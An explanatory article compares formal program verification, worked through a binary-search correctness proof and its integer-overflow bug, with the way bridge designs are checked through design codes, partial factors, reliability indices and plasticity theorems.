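# Formal verification of software compared with the engineering of bridges and other structures

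## What it means to prove a program correct

Formal verification means proving that a program or design meets a written specification for every input and state that the specification covers. Writers on software often compare it with structural engineering, where engineers show by calculation that a bridge will carry its loads before anyone builds it. The comparison is usually a complaint that engineers prove their bridges safe while programmers ship their code, wait for it to fail and then patch it.

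A common complaint is that software, unlike bridges, is not proved to work. Whether this is fair depends on the meaning of "prove". In a loose sense, a proof is a calculation checked against rules. A bridge designer calculates the forces that traffic, wind and the structure's own weight will produce, and compares them with what the structure can resist under a design code, a published set of rules that also fixes the safety margins. This is routine for structures, and most software ships without anything comparable, so the complaint is right in this sense. In a strict sense, a formal proof is a chain of logical steps from stated assumptions to a conclusion, written so that a computer can check every step. Here the complaint is backwards, because some software has such a proof and bridge designs ordinarily do not. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), an essay by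 a researcher in the field, gives as examples CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions), and seL4, the kernel at the core of an operating system.

### Mechanics and program analysis

*Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison by the computer scientists Xavier Rival and Kwangkeun Yi, in which engineers of every kind ask whether the thing they have designed will work as intended. Nature runs a building, a machine or a chemical process, so engineers answer the question using Newtonian mechanics, thermodynamics and the rest of physics. Because a computer runs a program, the corresponding knowledge is program analysis, the study of a program's text to find out what the program will do.

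Bernardi and colleagues add that people often need to know what a program will do before they run it. Their example is a one-line command that deletes everything in the user's home directory, which nobody should discover by trying it. A builder can load a finished wall to see whether it stands, and the designer has normally allowed for the forces beforehand. A trial run of a program may be dangerous or impossible before the software goes into service, and then people can only check it by reading the code.

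The parallel with structural engineering holds well for the question being answered, but less well for the knowledge used to answer it. An engineer's equations only approximate what steel and concrete do, whereas people chose the rules by which a computer runs a program and wrote them down in language definitions and processor manuals. A proof can therefore, in principle, use those rules exactly, but somebody has to put them into the proof and may leave one out.

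### Specifications, models and tests

Proving that a program works as intended requires a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do. The specification of a single routine usually consists of a precondition, which must hold when the routine starts, and a postcondition, which must hold when it finishes. Lucio (2017), in *A Tutorial on Using Dafny to Construct Verified Software*, treats the pair as a contract. The caller must ensure that the precondition holds. The routine's writer may rely on that and must ensure that the postcondition holds, so that the caller can rely on it.

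A proof also needs a model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. Strictly speaking, the proof is about the model. A structural engineer may model a bridge deck as a line with a certain stiffness. For a program, the model describes what each instruction does to the machine's memory.

Most programmers think of tests when asked how they would verify a piece of code. Meyer points out in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that one failed test proves a program wrong, but passing tests prove it right only if they cover every possible input, which is rarely feasible. A program that only multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

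A proof can cover every possible input to a program in the same way that school algebra covers every number. The identity (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² holds for all numbers because its derivation never uses the value of a or b. Reasoning about a program can likewise leave its inputs as letters. Loops make this harder because the number of times a loop repeats depends on the input, so one cannot write out the steps one by one. The solution is to use mathematical induction to prove a loop invariant, which is a statement that is true every time execution reaches the top of the loop, however many times the loop repeats.

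### A worked example: binary search

Binary search looks up a value in a sorted list. It compares the value with the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain it, and repeats on what is left, so a list of a billion elements takes about thirty rounds. The idea is simple, but programmers often get it wrong. *Binary Search Variants* (Dasdan, 2026) collects the evidence. Until 1960, every published version worked only for lists whose length was one less than a power of two. Jon Bentley, who taught courses at IBM and Bell Labs, asked professional programmers to write a binary search and gave them thirty minutes to test and fix it. About 90% of their programs still had bugs. A 1988 study found correct code in 5 of 20 textbooks.

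The version below follows Dasdan's first variant, except that it computes the midpoint with the more familiar formula. The list A has n elements, at positions 0 to n − 1, and t is the target.

```
low = 0
high = n
while low < high:
    mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if A[mid] = t:   return mid
    if A[mid] < t:   low = mid + 1
    else:            high = mid
return -1
```

The positions left to search run from low up to, but not including, high. Suppose the list is 2, 5, 8, 12, 16, 23, 38 and the target is 10. At first low is 0 and high is 7, so mid is 3. The element there is 12, which is too large, so high drops to 3. The next midpoint is 1, where the element is 5, which is too small, so low rises to 2. The midpoint is then 2, where the element is 8, so low rises to 3. Low now equals high, so the loop stops and the program returns −1, which means the target is not in the list.

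The precondition is that A is in ascending order, with repeats allowed. The postcondition is that if the program returns a position, the element at that position equals t, and if it returns −1, t appears nowhere in A. The invariant has three clauses:

- 0 ≤ low ≤ high ≤ n;
- every element before position low is smaller than t;
- every element at position high or later is larger than t.

To prove the program correct, one shows that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the postcondition when the loop ends.

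At the start, low is 0 and high is n. The first clause is clearly true. The second and third are also true, because there are no elements before position 0 and none at position n or beyond.

For the middle part, assume that the invariant holds and that low < high, since otherwise the loop would have stopped. The midpoint, rounded down, is then at least low and strictly less than high, so position mid is inside the list. If A[mid] equals t, the program returns mid, as the postcondition requires. If A[mid] is smaller than t, every element before it is smaller too, because the list is in order, so the program can move low to mid + 1 without breaking the second clause. The new low is still no greater than high, because mid was less than high. If A[mid] is larger than t, every element after it is larger too, so the program can move high down to mid.

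When the loop ends without finding the target, low is no longer less than high. It is not greater either, by the first clause, so the two are equal. Every element before low is too small, and every element at high or later is too large. Because low equals high, these two ranges cover the whole list, so the target is not in it and −1 is the right answer.

The argument so far shows that if the program finishes, its result is correct, a property that verifiers call partial correctness. Total correctness also requires that the program always finishes. It does, because high − low is never negative and each pass that does not return makes it smaller. If "low = mid + 1" is changed to "low = mid", all three parts of the argument above still hold, but the program can run forever. On a one-element list whose element is smaller than the target, mid is 0 and low stays at 0, so the loop never ends. The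 first of the five faulty binary searches in Meyer's tutorial has this mistake.

The argument doesn't depend on a particular list length, contents or target, so it applies to every sorted list and every target. Both steps that discard half the list rely on the precondition that the list is sorted, so the proof guarantees nothing for an unsorted list.

A verifier can check all of this mechanically. Meyer's tutorial refers readers to AutoProof, a tool from ETH Zurich that checks the same obligations by analysing the program's text without running it. Finding the invariant is harder to mechanise. In their survey *Loop invariants* (2012), Carlo Furia, Bertrand Meyer and Sergey Velder describe it as traditionally the job of the programmer or the person verifying the program, though techniques for inferring invariants automatically have since appeared.

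### The assumption about integers

The proof's step from low < high to low ≤ mid < high relies on a hidden assumption that integers have no maximum value. This is true in mathematics, but many programming languages use integers of fixed size. A signed 32-bit integer can be at most 2,147,483,647, and in Java a sum above this limit wraps around to a negative number that is 4,294,967,296 lower than the correct result.

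Suppose the search has narrowed to the positions between low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000. Both numbers fit in a signed 32-bit integer, but their sum, 3,100,000,000, is too large, so the machine stores −1,194,967,296 instead. The program halves this to get −597,483,648 and tries to read the element at that negative position.

Bentley used binary search to teach program proof in *Programming Pearls*, his collection of columns, where he proved his version correct by hand and then tested it. Automated verification was then "little more than talk", he wrote in the opening reproduced on O'Reilly's *Column 4* page. In *Extra, Extra*, a Google blog post, Joshua Bloch (2006), who had learned the subject from Bentley, revealed that Bentley's midpoint line overflows and that his own version, written for Java's standard library, had the same fault. The fault had been in the library for about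 nine years when it broke somebody's program.

Dasdan credits Bloch with the discovery in 2006, but the Java developers' bug database contains an earlier report. OpenJDK's *JDK 5045582* (2004) describes a user who searched a list of 1.1 billion bytes for its last element on 11 May 2004 and got an error about position −1,064,671,149. Working through the search by hand shows that the first five midpoints are correct. At the sixth, low is 1,065,625,000 and high is 1,099,999,999, so their sum exceeds the limit by about 18 million. The user's report also gave the correct fix, which adds one character.

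Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that one has to test it too. This is reasonable general advice, but testing would have been a poor remedy in this case, because the overflow needs a list of roughly a billion elements or more, which Bloch himself calls inconceivable in the 1980s. Even after the repair, Buchholz warned in *Big.java*, the accompanying test file, that a proper test "requires too much memory" and suggested a command that sets aside 25 gigabytes. Bentley's proof lacked a clause about the size of integers. He was partly aware of this gap, since Meyer quotes him conceding that the proof was unfinished by some standards and asking how one would show the absence of runtime errors such as "word overflow".

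Computing the midpoint as low + (high − low)/2 repairs the program and gives the same number in ordinary arithmetic. The proof that this is safe adds a precondition that n is at most 2,147,483,647. The invariant then keeps high − low between 0 and n, so the subtraction cannot overflow. Adding half of that difference to low gives at most high, so the addition cannot overflow either. Since every intermediate result is in range, machine arithmetic agrees with mathematical arithmetic, and the rest of the old proof still holds.

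Dasdan ran this argument through Dafny, a programming language from Microsoft Research with a built-in verifier, and included an assertion that the sum stays within 32 bits. Dafny rejected the old midpoint calculation, reporting that the assertion "might not hold", and accepted the new one. It also accepted every other correct routine in the paper and rejected five more that Dasdan had broken on purpose. For example, it reported a wrong loop condition as a possible access outside the list. Dafny's own integers are unbounded, so it checked for overflow only because Dasdan had written the assertion. Without it, Dafny would have accepted the faulty line, which Bentley's readers had also missed.

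Other tools offer the same choice as a setting. Gobra, a verifier for Go, has an option to turn on overflow checks and lets the user choose 32-bit or 64-bit integers, according to the *Overflow Checking* page of its manual. With the checks on, Gobra flags the old midpoint calculation and accepts the repaired one.

Whether a line of code is right can depend entirely on the rules of the language it is written in. Bloch's first repair for C and C++ added the two numbers as signed integers and only then reinterpreted the result. A reader pointed out that the C standard leaves the outcome of signed overflow undefined, so the repair was not guaranteed to work, and Bloch corrected his post in February 2008. Dasdan notes that Python's standard library still computes (lo + hi) // 2, which is harmless because Python's integers grow as large as they need to. Bernardi and colleagues give an even simpler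 example, a textbook definition of the factorial function (the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n) written in Haskell and OCaml, with only the punctuation differing. For the factorial of 30, Haskell returns the correct 33-digit number, but OCaml, whose standard integers have a fixed size, returns 458,793,068,007,522,304, which is too small by a factor of several hundred trillion.

### What the main tools can establish

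No tool can take an arbitrary program and an arbitrary interesting property of its behaviour and decide automatically, in finite time and without error, whether the program has the property. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing discovered this limit around 1936, and Henry Gordon Rice later extended it. It applies to programs in general, but a tool can still decide many particular cases. Bernardi and colleagues mention that for some restricted languages that are rich enough for writing device drivers, a tool can always decide whether a program halts.

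Tool builders therefore have to give something up. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, though it may fail to confirm a true one. It is complete if it confirms every true claim. OPLSS's *Program Analysis* (2023), a set of notes on lectures that Sukyoung Ryu gave at a programming-languages summer school, sorts the methods by what each keeps, along lines that Rival and Yi drew:

| Method | Automatic | Sound | Complete |
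|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | yes | no | yes |
| Bug finding (a search of the text for likely faults) | yes | no | no |
| Conservative static analysis | yes | yes | no |
| Model checking of a finite model | yes | yes, for the model | yes, for the model |
| Assisted proving | no | yes | varies |

Static analysis works on the program's text and computes a simplified picture that is certain to include everything the program could do. A basic kind keeps only a range for each variable. In binary search, low and high each lie between 0 and 2,147,483,647, so the analysis computes that their sum might reach 4,294,967,294 and correctly warns of overflow. It would also warn about the repaired line, because the ranges do not record that low never exceeds high, and so they allow low to be at its maximum while high − low is also large. Such an analysis is sound, meaning that the fault it looks for is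 absent if it raises no alarm, but incomplete, meaning that an alarm may be false and a person has to check it. More refined analyses keep track of relations between variables and raise fewer false alarms, but they take more computation.

Model checking explores every state that a finite model can reach. Meyer describes it as exhaustive testing of a simplified version of the program, since exhaustive testing of the original would be hopeless. It suits questions about order and timing, such as whether one value stays positive until another turns negative, and Microsoft has used it on Windows device drivers. An error found in the model may come from the simplification, in which case the tool or its user refines the model and tries again. The search cannot find errors that depend on details the model leaves out. For example, a model of binary search with lists of up to seven elements and unbounded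 integers would never reveal the overflow. With four-bit integers, the largest of which is 7, the model would reveal it immediately because 4 + 7 comes out as −5.

Automatic solvers take a logical formula and look for values that make it true. To prove a claim, a user gives the solver the claim's negation. If the solver establishes that no values satisfy the negation, the claim always holds. Any values it finds are a counterexample. Erkok's *Documentation.SBV.Examples.BitPrecise.BrokenSearch*, a worked example for a Haskell library that sends such problems to solvers, applies this method to the old and repaired midpoint calculations. For the old one, the solver found that low = 1,073,741,832 and high = 1,107,296,257 give a midpoint of −1,056,964,604. For the repaired one, it proved that no valid pair overflows and that the result always equals the true midpoint, without checking the roughly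 2.3 billion billion valid pairs one at a time.

Dafny also relies on a solver, Z3. As Lucio explains, Dafny translates a program and its annotations into logical conditions and passes them to Z3. When Z3 cannot prove a condition, the user has to supply intermediate steps. One of Lucio's example programs depends on 2³ᵏ − 3ᵏ being divisible by 5 for every k ≥ 1, which Dafny could not establish until the tutorial stated it as a separate lemma to prove. Because Dafny can need this kind of help, the OPLSS notes place it under assisted proving, even though much of what it does is automatic.

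Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are the most expressive verification tools and require the most from their users. The first such system, Automath, dates from 1967. A person or another program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the proof checker confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. Because every step is checked, the skill and reliability of the proof's author do not matter. Proofs can be very long. The proof of the four-colour theorem, which concerns the colouring of maps, takes about 60,000 lines of Rocq, and the one for the CompCert compiler takes about 42,000.

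Even then, a proof takes some things for granted, which verifiers call the trusted base. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* reduces this base to the specification and the proof checker, provided that a verified compiler produces the final machine code. The list should also include the hardware and the description of the machine's behaviour that the proof relies on. A proof assistant would have accepted Bentley's argument too if he had stated it for mathematical integers, because it is valid for them.

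## How a bridge design is shown to be safe before it is built

In structural verification, engineers compare the effects of the loads on each part of a bridge with that part's resistance. Europe's design codes for this are the Eurocodes, and EN 1990 contains the rules common to all of them. Its second-generation text is *Eurocode* (2023), from CEN, the European Committee for Standardization. Countries are still changing over, and the first generation remains the normal standard in the United Kingdom until 30 March 2028, according to the foreword of BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026). Designers of American highway bridges use the LRFD (load and resistance factor design) specifications of AASHTO, the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials. AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Issues 10th LRFD Bridge Design Spec Edition* announced the 10th edition.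 At least two-thirds of AASHTO's bridge committee must approve any change to the specifications.

Both codes use limit states, which are conditions a structure must not reach. EN 1990 separates ultimate limit states, such as collapse, from serviceability limit states, such as sagging or vibrating too much. AISC's *Steel Bridge Design Handbook* lists the four groups in the American code as strength, service, fatigue and fracture, and extreme events. The designer checks the relevant limit states for normal use, for construction and repair, and for accidents such as a fire or an impact. The list serves the same purpose as a program's specification, but a committee has already written most of it.

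### One beam, step by step

Suppose a steel beam spans 10 m between two supports. It carries a permanent load of 10 kilonewtons (kN) per metre from the weight of the beam and the deck, and a variable load of 15 kN per metre from traffic. A kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kg, so the traffic load is about 1.5 tonnes per metre.

Engineers base traffic loads on measurements. In the Netherlands, they have weighed moving vehicles on a motorway and used the data to calibrate a traffic model. *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (de Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023) takes its figures from this model. On a 50 m span with one slow and one fast lane, the traffic load exceeds 34 kN/m about once a day, 50 kN/m about once a year and 75 kN/m about once in 12,500 years. Any load could be exceeded, so the design code has to pick a value and add a margin.

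Partial factors provide the margin. The designer multiplies the permanent load by 1.35 and the variable load, which is harder to predict, by 1.5:

1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 15 = 36 kN/m

The engineer next finds the internal forces. The bending moment measures how strongly the load bends the beam at a given cross-section, and here it is greatest in the middle. The total load is 360 kN, so each support pushes up with 180 kN. About the middle of the beam, the push from the left support has a moment of 180 × 5 = 900 kNm. The load on the left half is also 180 kN, centred 2.5 m from the middle, and has an opposing moment of 180 × 2.5 = 450 kNm. The steel has to supply the remaining 450 kNm. The general formula is wL²/8, where w is the load per metre and L is the span.

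When the beam bends, its top shortens and its bottom stretches, and the stress is greatest at those two faces. The steel begins to yield, or deform permanently, at a stress of 355 MPa (355 N/mm²). Multiplying this stress by the section modulus, which depends only on the shape and size of the cross-section, gives the beam's resistance, the moment at which yielding begins. For a section modulus of 1,500 cm³, the resistance is 355 N/mm² × 1,500,000 mm³ = 532.5 million N·mm, or about 532 kNm.

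Designers also divide the strength of most materials by a partial factor. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists factors of 1.5 for concrete in compression, 1.15 for reinforcing bars and 1.0 for the yielding of structural steel. Because the factor for steel is 1.0, the 532 kNm needs no reduction. The nominal strength of steel already contains a margin. In the paper's statistical model, only about one piece in 10,000 is weaker than the nominal strength, and the average piece is 20% stronger.

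Since 450 is less than 532, the beam passes this check with about 15% of its resistance to spare. The designer must also check that it can carry the 180 kN of shear at each support and that it does not sag too far. If the beam is 450 mm deep, it sags 46 mm under the loads without their partial factors. A client who allows 1/250 of the span, or 40 mm, would have to reject it even though it is strong enough.

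### Why the calculation covers every smaller load

The designer has checked one load, but the beam will carry many different ones. On a beam with a support at each end, adding a downward load never reduces the bending moment at any cross-section between the supports, so removing load never increases it. If the load is at most 36 kN/m at each point, the moment is therefore at most 450 kNm, whether the traffic covers the whole beam, half of it or a few scattered patches. Like the proof for binary search, this argument covers infinitely many cases without checking each one.

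It fails when load on one part of a structure relieves another part. Suppose the same beam continues for 4 m beyond its right-hand support. Load on this overhang pushes its end down and lifts the middle of the span. With 36 kN/m everywhere, the moment at midspan is 306 kNm. If the traffic leaves the overhang but stays on the span, the moment rises to 396 kNm, so a designer who checked only the case with traffic everywhere could choose a beam that is too weak.

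Even permanent load raises this problem, because nobody knows it exactly. The Eurocode factor is 1.35 where such a load does harm and 1.0 where it helps. Using 1.0 on the overhang raises the moment to 410 kNm. For simplicity, the code often lets designers apply a single factor to all the self-weight, unless the design is sensitive to how the weight varies from place to place. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible committee, compares the two approaches on two beams. The bending moments differ by about 6% for one beam and about two-thirds for the other.

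The resistance calculated above is valid only if something, such as the deck, braces the beam against buckling. The upper part of the beam is in compression, and a long thin part in compression can bow sideways well before the steel yields. For an IPE 450, a standard European section with a section modulus of 1,500 cm³, the textbook formula for an ideal beam gives buckling at about 180 kNm if nothing holds the top in place over the 10 m. That is a third of the calculated resistance, and ordinary traffic would exceed it. If a designer forgets the bracing, checking the arithmetic will not reveal the error.

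A small load can be worse than a large one if it causes resonance, which happens when a force repeats in time with a structure's own vibration and the movement builds up from one cycle to the next. If the structure has 1% of the damping needed to prevent oscillation, the movement eventually reaches 50 times what the same force would cause if it were steady. People walking can cause resonance in a light footbridge, and the 2023 edition of EN 1990 added guidance on checking for it.

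Where designers apply the partial factor also matters when forces do not grow in proportion to loads. A cable with no initial tension sags further as the load grows, which makes it carry the load more efficiently. Multiplying the load by 1.5 therefore multiplies the tension by only about 1.3, and some of the intended margin is lost. Formichi explains that designers of cables and membranes apply the factor to the calculated force instead of the load for this reason.

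### The reliability index

Factors such as 1.35 and 1.5 are meant to make failure sufficiently unlikely, and engineers measure this with the reliability index, β. Let R be the resistance and S the effect of the loads, both uncertain, with means μR and μS and standard deviations σR and σS. If they vary independently, then

β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Suppose the resistance averages 500 kNm with a standard deviation of 40, and the load effect averages 300 kNm with a standard deviation of 30. The margin between them averages 200 kNm. Its standard deviation is √(1,600 + 900) = 50, so β is 4. The structure fails if the margin falls below zero, which is four standard deviations below its mean. If both quantities are normally distributed, the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000.

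A code committee can use the same numbers to derive partial factors from β. This structure is most likely to fail with a resistance 3.2 standard deviations below its mean and a load effect 2.4 standard deviations above its mean, where both equal 372 kNm. The committee can therefore make a rule that designers use a resistance of 372 kNm instead of 500 and a load effect of 372 kNm instead of 300. Any design of this kind that satisfies the rule has a β of at least 4, and the designer never needs to calculate a probability. However, the committee must choose one set of factors for many structures, so the rule is only approximate for each of them.

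The first LRFD code, published in 1994, was the first American bridge code to quantify its level of safety. According to ASPIRE (2008), a magazine about concrete bridges, that level was unknown under the older rules, although few bridges failed. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017) describes how the code's writers set each load two standard deviations above its mean and then adjusted the resistance factors to bring β close to its target. The writers used statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s.

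The table's Eurocode values are the recommended ones given by de Vries and colleagues, who use the first-generation text. The American values come from AASHTO (2010). RC1 to RC3 are reliability classes, and RC3 is for structures whose failure would do the most harm.

| Code and class | Period | Target β | Nominal probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurocode, RC1 | 50 years | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
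| Eurocode, RC2 | 50 years | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Eurocode, RC3 | 50 years | 4.3 | 1 in 120,000 |
| Eurocode, RC1 | 1 year | 4.2 | 1 in 75,000 |
| Eurocode, RC2 | 1 year | 4.7 | 1 in 770,000 |
| Eurocode, RC3 | 1 year | 5.2 | 1 in 10 million |
| AASHTO, main strength check | 75 years | 3.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| AASHTO, main strength check | 1 year | 4.6 | 1 in 370,000 |

A value of β means little without the period it covers. National rules commonly require RC3 bridges to meet 4.3 over 100 years instead of 50, which is stricter. De Vries and colleagues also point out that the one-year and 50-year Eurocode values match only if failure in one year is independent of failure in the next. That is unrealistic, because the bridge has the same beams every year. A weak beam will probably fail early, so one that has survived for a decade is probably not weak. In their model, a concrete bridge that neither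 deteriorates nor carries more traffic over time is therefore least reliable in its first year. When it just meets 4.3 over 100 years, its lowest annual β is 4.9, below the 5.2 in the table.

The targets are also averages. Köhler and colleagues calculated β for 810 combinations of material, type of failure and load under the second-generation factors. The average, weighted by how common each case is, was 3.74, close to the central target of 3.8 over 50 years. Individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, a failure probability of roughly 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. These figures depend on the assumed statistics, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that structures have failed more often because of this variation. Separate factors of 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for other variable loads, with 1.19 for permanent loads, would halve the scatter. Formichi quotes the reasons for caution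 about such a large change: the theory is open to question, the existing factors have no record of poor performance and the economic consequences could be large.

### Checking, testing and inspection

A β of 3.8 allows for ordinary variation in loads and materials but not for blunders. A note in EN 1990, which Formichi reproduces, states that the document "does not make allowance for gross human errors". The code lists its assumptions: qualified people design the structure, skilled people build it under supervision with the specified materials, and the owner maintains it and uses it as the designers expected. These assumptions correspond to a proof's trusted base, and much of the work around a bridge goes into making sure they hold.

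An annex to EN 1990 sets out levels of design checking and of inspection during construction, which each country can adapt. For a major bridge, engineers from a separate organisation commonly make their own calculation and compare the results. This catches slips, but if both teams make the same wrong assumption about how the bridge carries its loads, they will agree on the wrong answer. Computers may have made this problem worse. The Institution of Structural Engineers observes that slow hand calculation used to give designers time to rethink their model, and that the difficulty of modelling a structure realistically has become more apparent now that results arrive quickly.

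Tests support the numbers that go into the calculation. Suppliers test steel before delivery, and de Vries and colleagues note that this removes steel below the nominal yield strength, which matters because the weakest pieces contribute most to the probability of failure. Builders crush samples of the concrete they pour. In some countries, engineers also park lorries of known weight on a finished bridge and measure how far it sags. The 450 mm beam above should sag about 28 mm under its traffic load of 15 kN/m. If it sagged much more, something in the model would be wrong. This test covers only one load on one day, so it is mainly useful for checking the model, which covers the other loads.

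Bridges must be inspected in service because steel rusts, cracks grow and traffic gets heavier. When inspectors find damage, or a bridge reaches the end of its intended life, engineers repeat the verification with the new information. They usually accept a lower β because, as JCSS's *Target Reliability* explains, strengthening an old bridge costs far more than adding steel at the design stage. According to De Vries and colleagues, the Dutch public works agency uses a β of 4.3 over 100 years for a new bridge, 3.3 over 30 years for one built before 2012, and a minimum of 2.5 over 15 years on secondary roads. Engineers there normally don't count a concrete bridge's decades of survival as evidence of its strength, which errs on the safe side.

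### The lower-bound theorem

In a beam with two simple supports, the loads alone determine the bending moments. Most real structures have more supports or connections than they need to stand, so the forces also depend on how stiff each part is, how well the parts fit and whether a foundation has settled by a few millimetres. A designer cannot know all these details in advance. The lower-bound theorem of plasticity is the closest thing in structural design to a proof of safety, because it shows that, under certain conditions, a designer can establish that a structure is safe without knowing them.

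The lower bound theorem states that if a designer can find a distribution of internal forces that balances a given load and nowhere exceeds the strength of the material, the structure will not collapse under any smaller load distributed in the same way. These forces don't have to be the ones that actually occur in the structure. Aleksei Gvozdev proved the theorem in the Soviet Union in the 1930s, and Daniel Drucker, William Prager and Herbert Greenberg proved it independently in the United States around 1950.

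Suppose both ends of the 10 m beam are firmly clamped, and every cross-section can resist 532 kNm. One designer ignores the clamping and uses a maximum moment of wL²/8, which allows 42.6 kN/m. Another assumes perfectly rigid clamps and elastic behaviour, which gives a maximum moment of wL²/12 at the ends and allows 63.9 kN/m. A third assumes equal moments of wL²/16 at the ends and in the middle, which allows 85.2 kN/m. Probably none of the designers has the forces in the beam right, but all three answers are safe because each distribution balances the load. The third answer is the actual collapse load.

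The proof compares two energy balances. A beam collapses when enough cross-sections reach their full moment, Mp, and turn like stiff hinges. Let θ be the angle through which each hinge turns, and let W be the work that the design load does as the beam moves. If collapse happens at λ times the design load, the work done by the load equals the energy that the hinges absorb:

λW = Σ Mp|θ|

The designer's moments, M, balance the design load. By the principle of virtual work, any set of moments in balance with a load satisfies the same kind of equation for any small movement of the structure, so

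W = Σ Mθ

No M is larger than Mp, so the second sum cannot be larger than the first, and therefore W ≤ λW. Since W is positive, λ is at least 1, so the beam cannot collapse below the design load.

The theorem also applies when only some spans carry traffic. If one set of moments is safe for traffic on the left span and another is safe for traffic on the right, their average balances half the traffic on each span and cannot exceed the strength either. For two spans with uniform traffic, a designer can check four cases (neither span loaded, left only, right only, and both) to cover every intermediate amount of traffic.

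The assumptions are strict:

- The material is ductile, so a cross-section that has reached its full moment keeps it while it deforms further. Structural steel usually behaves like this, but glass and cast iron do not.
- The structure moves so little before collapse that its original shape can serve for the calculation, and nothing buckles.
- Yielding follows a rule called normality, which fixes the direction of plastic deformation for each combination of stresses. Sliding with friction breaks it.
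- The loads act slowly enough for inertia not to matter.
- The loads do not repeat so often that cracks grow or small permanent deformations accumulate.

Jacques Heyman extended this reasoning to masonry. He assumed that stone never crushes, joints cannot resist being pulled apart, and blocks do not slide. Under these assumptions, an arch will stand if an engineer can draw one line of thrust (the path along which compression travels) that balances the loads and stays inside the stonework. The line does not have to be the real one, which may shift whenever a support moves slightly.

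### Machine-checked proofs in structural mechanics

Engineers and mathematicians proved these results on paper. For most real bridges, designers also use a computer program to find the forces, usually by the finite element method. The program divides the structure into small cells, approximates the displacement in each by a simple polynomial and solves the equations that join the cells. A complete formal proof that its answer is right would have to show that the underlying equations have a solution, that each cell is well defined, that the assembled approximation is close to the solution, and that the code computes this approximation despite rounding.

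The key result on whether a solution exists is the Lax–Milgram theorem, which guarantees exactly one solution for a broad class of such equations. *The Lax–Milgram Theorem. A detailed proof to be formalized in Coq* (Clément and Martin, 2016) sets out the proof in 101 pages so that others could enter it into a proof assistant, and a Coq proof followed. *Formalising Linear Elliptic PDE Theory in Lean 4* (Soto Franco and Marshall-Stevens, 2026) proves in Lean that a general family of equations has solutions, and that these are smooth if the data are smooth enough. AI agents running Claude models wrote the Lean library under Soto Franco's direction, while the two mathematicians chose the theorems and checked that the Lean statements matched their intended meaning. The equations in this work have a single unknown quantity, such as temperature, whereas displacement in a solid has three components,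 and the usual proof that a solution exists for it also needs Korn's inequality.

*A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (Boldo, Clément and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the most common kind of cell, built on triangles, tetrahedra and their equivalents in any number of dimensions. It proves that the values at a cell's nodes determine exactly one polynomial. Otherwise, the shape of the approximation within a cell would be ambiguous. The formalization contains about 45,000 lines of Rocq and more than 7,000 definitions, lemmas and other statements. It does not yet cover joining the cells, bounding the error of the approximation or checking a C++ program. An earlier project proved a complete program correct, but only for the one-dimensional wave equation, which describes, for example, a vibrating string.

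No bridge or building appears to have a published machine-checked proof of its design. A proof assistant could already check that no load up to 36 kN/m produces a moment above 532 kNm in this section's beam, since the argument is only a few lines of algebra. The proof would have to assume the steel's yield strength of 355 MPa, the traffic load and the bracing against buckling, and engineers would still need tests, measurements and site inspections to justify those assumptions.

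## The view that cost, custom and law explain the gap

On this view, people could prove far more software correct than they do. They rarely try because proof has been expensive, repair is cheap, few programmers learn the methods and almost no law requires proof. The reverse is true of bridges, where analyzing a design costs little compared with repairing the structure, engineers learn the methods as part of their training, and the law usually requires the analysis.

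Tony Hoare, the computer scientist who in 1969 set out rules for reasoning with preconditions and postconditions, made the best-known complaint of this kind. *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (Hoare, 1980), his Turing Award lecture, printed in 1981, describes a compiler he had worked on in the early 1960s. Each time a compiled program used an array (a numbered list of values), it first checked that the requested position was inside the array. The company later asked customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks to gain speed, and they unanimously said no. Hoare was horrified that language designers in 1980 still had not learned this lesson. He said that in any respectable branch of engineering, leaving out such precautions "would have long been against the law".

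Hoare's remark was about checks that a program makes while it runs, not about proof, so it is better evidence about custom than about cost. Programmers still leave out such checks, even though they take little effort to add, so the cost of proof cannot be the only reason programmers do without it. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike made its software read a 21st entry from an array of 20. About 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and Bernardi and colleagues list the missing check among the causes.

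Ignorance of the methods also has a long history. *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)* (henry, 1986), a post to an online forum on computer risks, reproduces Hoare's complaint about people who had "never even heard of the possibility" of proving a program correct. Today the problem is more often reluctance. After nearly a decade of teaching the subject, Bernardi and colleagues find that most students do not see why a mathematical approach deserves their attention. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock, 2019) reports from two surveys that many practitioners consider formal methods promising but hard to learn, expensive and difficult to maintain. Some of these objections may be prejudice. Amazon's engineers needed only two or three weeks to get useful results from TLA+, a language for describing and checking designs, though they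 mostly used it to model-check designs, which is much easier than proving finished code.

### What a proof costs

The effort that verification takes is best documented for seL4, an operating system kernel that its designers kept as small as they could. Klein et al. (2009) report 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel, says the proof would fill about 3,500 A4 pages. The proof did not cover 1,200 lines of start-up code or 600 lines of assembly language.

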